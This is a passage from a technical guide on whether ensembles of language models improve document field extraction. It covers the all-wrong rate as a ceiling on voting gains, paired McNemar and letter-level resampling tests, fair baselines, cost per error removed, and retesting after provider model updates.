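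A second model can help detect confident errors without producing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the tokens are under that second model. This takes a single pass through the second model and works best when the first model is confidently wrong and the second assigns the wrong answer a low probability. The signal fails, as a vote does, if both models favour the same wrong value.

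Evidence from outside extraction also suggests that disagreement between models adds information to a single model's uncertainty. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), disagreement predicted failures on two sets of mathematics problems better than the model's own entropy did. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined disagreement with the variation among one model's samples, which raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points on a question-answering dataset and a summarisation dataset when the system had to accept 90% of answers.

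Finding errors among answers on which two models agree is harder, because disagreement can't reveal them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on both models' internal activity to detect such errors. It had an AUC of 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A classifier using only the better model's activity did slightly better. Classifiers trained to recognise true claims did best, reaching an AUC of 0.90.

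## Testing whether the combination pays

A clinic or an accounts department has to test combinations on a random sample of its own recent documents, though trials on other people's documents can suggest which ones to try. Someone who has not seen the models' answers records the correct values, every candidate model extracts every field, and software marks each answer right or wrong. Those marks are enough to calculate how much a combination could improve accuracy, whether an observed improvement is more than chance, and how much each removed error costs.

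### The most that any vote could gain

The first step is to count the fields on which every model is wrong. A vote returns an answer that at least one member gave, and so does a router, which is software that picks one model for each question. Neither can be right when all the members are wrong. The share of fields on which this happens is the *all-wrong rate*. The *oracle*, an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever any member has one, fails only on those fields:

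accuracy of the oracle = 1 − all-wrong rate

largest possible gain over the best member = best member's error rate − all-wrong rate

Chen measured these quantities for 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The best model was right on 83.6% and the oracle on 94.8%, so a perfect selector would have gained 11.2 points.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the all-wrong rate, so Chen uses the lower end of the rate's confidence interval to calculate a limit on the gain. Suppose three models extract tumour size from 200 letters. The best is wrong on 30 letters and all three are wrong on 18, so a vote could correct at most 12, a gain of 6 percentage points. The lower 95% limit for 18 out of 200 is 5.9%. If the best model's true error rate is 15%, then no vote or router can gain more than 9.1 points, with 95% confidence. A user who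 would need a larger gain to justify the extra models can reject the combination without further testing. Chen calls this a zero-dollar certificate because it requires no trained router, but it still requires correct answers for the sample. If the models are never all wrong in the sample, the lower limit is zero and the certificate rules out very little.

Real selectors may fall far short of the oracle's score. Chen built four routers for a pool of 15 models, in which the best single model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%. One router captured about 9% of the possible gain, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Two scored lower than the best single model, and the fourth always chose that model.

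### Why correlations cannot replace the count

Pairwise error correlations do not determine how often three or more models are all wrong at once. The table adapts an example from Chen's proof, with three models extracting a yes-or-no field from four letters.

| Letter | Models wrong in arrangement 1 | Models wrong in arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
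| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |
| All-wrong rate | 0% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 25% | 75% |

In both arrangements, each model is wrong on half of the letters and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so every error correlation is zero and the effective number of votes is the same. The oracle is right on every letter in arrangement 1 and on only three in arrangement 2, yet the vote does much worse in arrangement 1. A low all-wrong rate is therefore no reason by itself to expect an accurate vote.

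In large pools, correlations can greatly understate how often all the models are wrong together. Chen fitted a statistical model to the average correlation on the mathematics problems, and it predicted that all 67 models would be wrong 2.1% of the time, less than half the observed rate. The discrepancy was absent for pairs and grew with the size of the pool. It may be small for an ensemble of three, but counting the fields that all three models get wrong takes no more work than calculating the correlations.

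### Joint failures when answers are open

The form of the question also affects how often every model fails. On 130 graduate-level science questions with four options each, Chen's models were never all wrong. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. That rate rises to 24.1% if all the judges must accept an answer and falls to 3.8% if one is enough.

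Part of the difference comes from guessing. As with the Colombian law questions, when many models guess among four options, at least one will nearly always be right, so multiple choice can hide questions that no model can answer. Removing the options also made the questions harder, with average accuracy falling from 66% to 51% among the models and questions in both versions.

Dates, sizes and drug names can take many values, so the models may all be wrong at once more often on these fields than on yes-or-no fields. But the correct value usually appears in the document among a few plausible alternatives, so extraction resembles multiple choice more than free-response science questions do. Chen did not test extraction, so users should count how often every model is wrong for each type of field.

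In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 extraction systems on 100 synthetic documents that they had designed to be difficult. The best system, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5, extracted 61 documents without an error. At least one of the top three systems extracted 84 of the documents without an error, and at least one of the 18 did so for 91. A selector that always picked the best of the top three outputs would therefore gain 23 documents over the best system alone. Running the best system again might achieve some of that gain, since each system had only one run. Merging the top three systems' records field by field could in principle do better than 84, because the systems may have different fields right in the other 16 documents.

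Before accepting an all-wrong rate, someone should check the fields that every model got wrong against the documents, because mistakes in the reference data make the ceiling look lower than it is. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, the hospital's routinely collected reference data was mismatched in about 7.5% of cases. Zhang, Xu and colleagues inspected errors that many systems shared, because wrong reference values, ambiguous instructions or badly rendered pages can cause them.

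### Answers that no member gave

The ceiling applies only to methods that return one of the members' answers. If two models rate a patient's symptoms 4 and 6 and the correct score is 5, both are wrong but their mean is right. If three models each leave a different drug off a list, all three lists are wrong, but a vote on each drug recovers the full list. The ceiling still applies to each vote on a single item. For numeric and list fields like these, the user has to score the combined answer directly.

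A language model that merges the members' answers can also write a new one, so when it succeeds after every member has failed, it may have combined useful parts of their answers or solved the problem itself. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, separated these explanations by asking the same model to answer again without seeing the earlier attempts. The test used a small Qwen model, 60 competition mathematics problems and sets of four candidate solutions.

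| Correct candidates | Plurality vote | Merging model | Same model starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When all the candidates were wrong, the merging model recovered some correct answers, but it would have recovered more by starting afresh without reading them, though this comparison rests on only about 20 problems. With at least two correct candidates, merging was clearly better than starting afresh, but a plain vote did at least as well and needed no further query. Merging did not differ statistically significantly from starting afresh when one candidate was correct, or from voting when two or more were.

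Merging can combine partial answers into a correct one. In a constructed task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and two wrong candidates each supplied one of them. The merging model was right 76.7% of the time with the candidates and never without them.

The same control would work in extraction. The user can give the merging model the letter without the other models' records and see whether its accuracy falls. If accuracy doesn't fall, the merging model could do the job alone.

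### The error left in an endlessly large ensemble

Turkmen and colleagues calculated how low the error can go if a user keeps adding equally accurate models. For true-or-false answers, they give each model a hidden score on every question:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × model's own part

Both parts vary from question to question according to a standard normal distribution, and the model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. With endlessly many models, the individual parts average out, so the majority is wrong whenever √ρ times the shared part is below the threshold. For models that are right 90% of the time, the threshold is −1.28. If ρ is 0.5, the shared part must be below −1.28/√0.5 = −1.81, which happens on about 3.5% of questions. In general,

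lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Latent correlation is higher than the error correlation measured on right-or-wrong answers. In this example, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.25. An error correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.7, which raises the lowest possible error to about 6%.

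Chen objects that this kind of statistical model is too optimistic. Under such a model, the chance that all the language models are wrong falls towards zero as the pool grows, although the vote's error does not. If some questions are too hard for every language model, neither figure can fall below the share of such questions. The mathematics results support the objection, since all 67 language models failed together more than twice as often as the statistical model predicted, even when Chen gave each pair its own correlation.

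However, Turkmen and colleagues found that their statistical model closely matched how many of 12 language models were wrong together on true-or-false medical statements. Chen found the discrepancy in larger pools and on open-ended tasks, so the calculated floor may be a fair guide for yes-or-no fields but too low for fields with open-ended values.

### Counting what the vote fixes and breaks

The second step is to compare the vote with the best model field by field. In Poser and colleagues' trial, the best model made 52 errors in 540 values and the vote made 36. These totals don't show how many of the model's errors the vote corrected or how many new ones it introduced. It might have corrected 24 and introduced 8, or corrected 50 and introduced 34. Errors fall by 16 either way, but the second pattern is weaker evidence that voting helps, because the vote changed many more answers for the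 same net gain.

*McNemar's test* uses only the fields on which one method is right and the other wrong:

statistic = (fixed − broken)²/(fixed + broken)

If the vote has no real effect, it should break about as many fields as it fixes, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

| | 24 fixed, 8 broken | 50 fixed, 34 broken |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's statistic | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a difference this large with no real effect | 0.5% | 8% |
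| 95% interval for the fall in error rate | 0.9 to 5.0 points | −0.4 to 6.3 points |

Treating the two error rates as coming from separate samples would give about 7% in both cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons because models tend to find the same questions hard, and pairing removes much of that shared variation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the formula above for McNemar's test, or a version called mid-p, to the more cautious exact conditional test.

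The counts also show why adding a weaker model is risky. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, notes that the answers only the stronger model has right outnumber those only the weaker one has right by exactly the difference in their accuracy. Suppose one model is right on 90% of fields and another on 85%. If only the weaker model is right on 4% of fields, only the stronger one is right on 9%. To be more accurate than the stronger model alone, a combination rule must choose the weaker model's answer at more than 2.25 times the rate when only the weaker model is right as when only the stronger one is. In Ali's tests of weighted votes between pairs of ten open models, the balance of fixed and broken answers explained at least 96% of the variation in gains, while raw error correlation explained at most 9%.

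### Resampling documents instead of fields

McNemar's test assumes that the fields are independent, but the 540 values come from only 30 letters, and one bad scan or unusual template can affect many fields in the same letter. The table shows two ways the vote could fix 24 fields and break 8.

| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with one field fixed | 20 | 0 |
| Letters with five fields fixed | 0 | 4 |
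| Letters with one field broken | 4 | 4 |
| Letters with one fixed and one broken | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary McNemar statistic | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Statistic adjusted for letters | 10.7 | 2.5 |

The adjusted statistic comes from Durkalski and colleagues. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it to compare patients' answers with those of their relatives, because each pair had answered several questions. When every letter has the same number of fields, it is

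adjusted statistic = (sum of d)²/(sum of d²)

where d is the number of fields fixed minus the number broken in one letter. In the concentrated case, nearly all the benefit comes from four letters, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

Resampling whole documents does the same job and works for any measure, including F1:

1. Draw 30 letters at random from the 30 in the sample, allowing repeats, and keep all the fields of each letter drawn.
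2. Calculate the difference between the vote and the best model on those letters.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Resampling individual fields instead of whole letters would usually give an interval that is too narrow. In Miller's examples, accounting for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error of a model's score by 1.1 to 3.05. The largest increase came from a reading test with many questions about each passage, much as a letter has many fields. The standard error of a difference between two methods may increase less, because some of the difficulty they share cancels out.

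If fields were independent, a test would need about 530 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point improvement when the vote fixes three fields for each one it breaks. If the vote instead fixes 50 for every 34 it breaks, the test would need about 1,390. A sample of 30 letters with 18 fields each provides 540 fields, which is barely enough for the first case even before allowing for the clustering of errors within letters.

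### Choosing the best member on separate data

The third step is to make the comparison fair. The highest score on a sample is often partly due to luck. Suppose five models are each right on 90% of fields in the long run and make errors independently. On a sample of 200 fields, the highest of their scores will average about 92.5%. A vote that is right 92% of the time would then appear worse than the top-scoring model, although it is more accurate than any of the five.

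Choosing the ensemble on the test sample creates the opposite bias. Ten candidates can form 120 groups of three, and the highest score among them is probably partly due to luck. The user should therefore split the documents in two, choose the best model and the ensemble on one half, and compare them on the other. The user should also set prompts, weights and thresholds on the first half. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results allows every document to be used for testing. Tieman and Markou used 20 random splits when they matched groups of models on half of the questions and scored them on the rest.

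If the software can use a different model for each field, the baseline is the best model for each field, again chosen on the first half.

Testing several ensembles also raises the chance of a false success. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), Mandujano Reyes simulated six comparisons among four equally good models and found at least one false difference 19% of the time, although each test had a nominal error rate of 5%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ before correction for multiple comparisons and three after it. One suitable correction is Holm's, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used it with McNemar tests on 1,664 paired answers.

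### What else the money could buy

The fourth step is to compare the three-model ensemble with other ways of spending the same amount, the most obvious being to run one stronger model. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 extracted 34 documents perfectly at 20.0 cents a page, and Opus 5.5 extracted 61 at 41.2 cents. Two runs of Sonnet would cost about as much as one run of Opus, but a vote between two runs cannot improve on a single run. Running all three top systems would cost 173 cents a page, more than four times the price of Opus alone.

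Equal cost means equal money, because the number of queries can be misleading when models differ in price. In Chen's list of June 2026 prices, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.18. Merging also uses a different mix of input and output tokens from answering afresh. When all the candidate answers were wrong, Farmanfarmaian's merging model used an average of 18,722 input tokens and produced 1,737 output tokens, while the fresh attempt used 218 and produced 8,310.

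Repeated sampling from the best model is another baseline for the combination. Chen compared similarly accurate models with repeated samples, keeping the number of answers equal, which is the right design when the models cost about the same.

A cheaper remedy, such as a better text scan or a clearer field definition, might fix the fields that every model gets wrong. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* recommends starting with small, targeted changes to a prompt, so that the user can tell which change affected the results.

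Fixing some of the faults that models share may require training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested extraction from bank cheques and found that every commercial system did worst on the date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 false dates and 304 correct ones, and GPT-4.1 had the same fault to a lesser degree. Small Qwen models trained on cheques matched or beat the commercial systems on this field because they learned to copy the date from the right place.

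The following example uses invented prices and results. The best model costs 2 cents a letter and makes 52 errors in 30 test letters. The user plans to process 10,000 letters, so the expected total is about 17,300 errors.

| Change | Extra cost | Errors in 30 letters | Errors removed in 10,000 letters | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two models and vote | $400 | 36 | 5,333 | 7.5 cents |
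| Use one stronger model | $400 | 40 | 4,000 | 10 cents |
| Run the best model three times and vote | $400 | 49 | 1,000 | 40 cents |
| Clarify the field definitions | $300, once | 42 | 3,333 | 9 cents |
| Improve the text scan | $100 | 47 | 1,667 | 6 cents |

The vote removes the most errors, and it pays for itself if an error costs the user more than 7.5 cents. But the ranking depends on the number of letters. The user pays to clarify the definitions only once, so for 100,000 letters that work would cost only 0.9 cents per error removed.

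Two remedies may also correct the same errors, so their gains overlap. Suppose clearer definitions cut the errors to 42 and the vote then cuts them to 33. The vote now removes 3,000 errors per 10,000 letters instead of 5,333, and its cost per error removed rises to 13.3 cents. The user should therefore apply the cheap fixes first and then test the vote again.

### After a provider changes a model

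A provider can change a model without telling its users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found 37 suspected changes across seven providers and 29 endpoints (the addresses through which software calls a model). Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be more stable. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises users to stay on one model version where the provider allows it and to rerun their tests after every update, even a minor one.

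Automatic checks can detect many unannounced changes cheaply. The tracking study compared the probabilities that a model assigned to tokens over time. For services that don't provide probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses inputs for which even a tiny change in the model can greatly alter the output. Neither method shows whether extraction has become better or worse, so the user also needs a fixed set of scored documents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set when the provider, model version or prompt changes, and after major changes to the documents.

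An overall score can hide a decline in one field if another improves. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal problems that overall measures miss, and it proposes blocking an update until it meets set standards. For an ensemble, the user should recheck at least the following:

| Recheck | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Format of the output | The software may no longer read or align the records correctly |
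| Accuracy of each member on each field | The best member and the right weights may be different |
| All-wrong rate | The models may share more or fewer errors |
| Fields fixed and broken by the vote | The vote may no longer beat the best member |
| Coverage and error among agreed fields | The threshold for automatic acceptance may let more errors through |

Improving one model can make it more accurate than the ensemble. If three independent models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no fields and an update raises one of them to 99%, their majority vote is right on 98.8%, so the user would do better to run the improved model alone.
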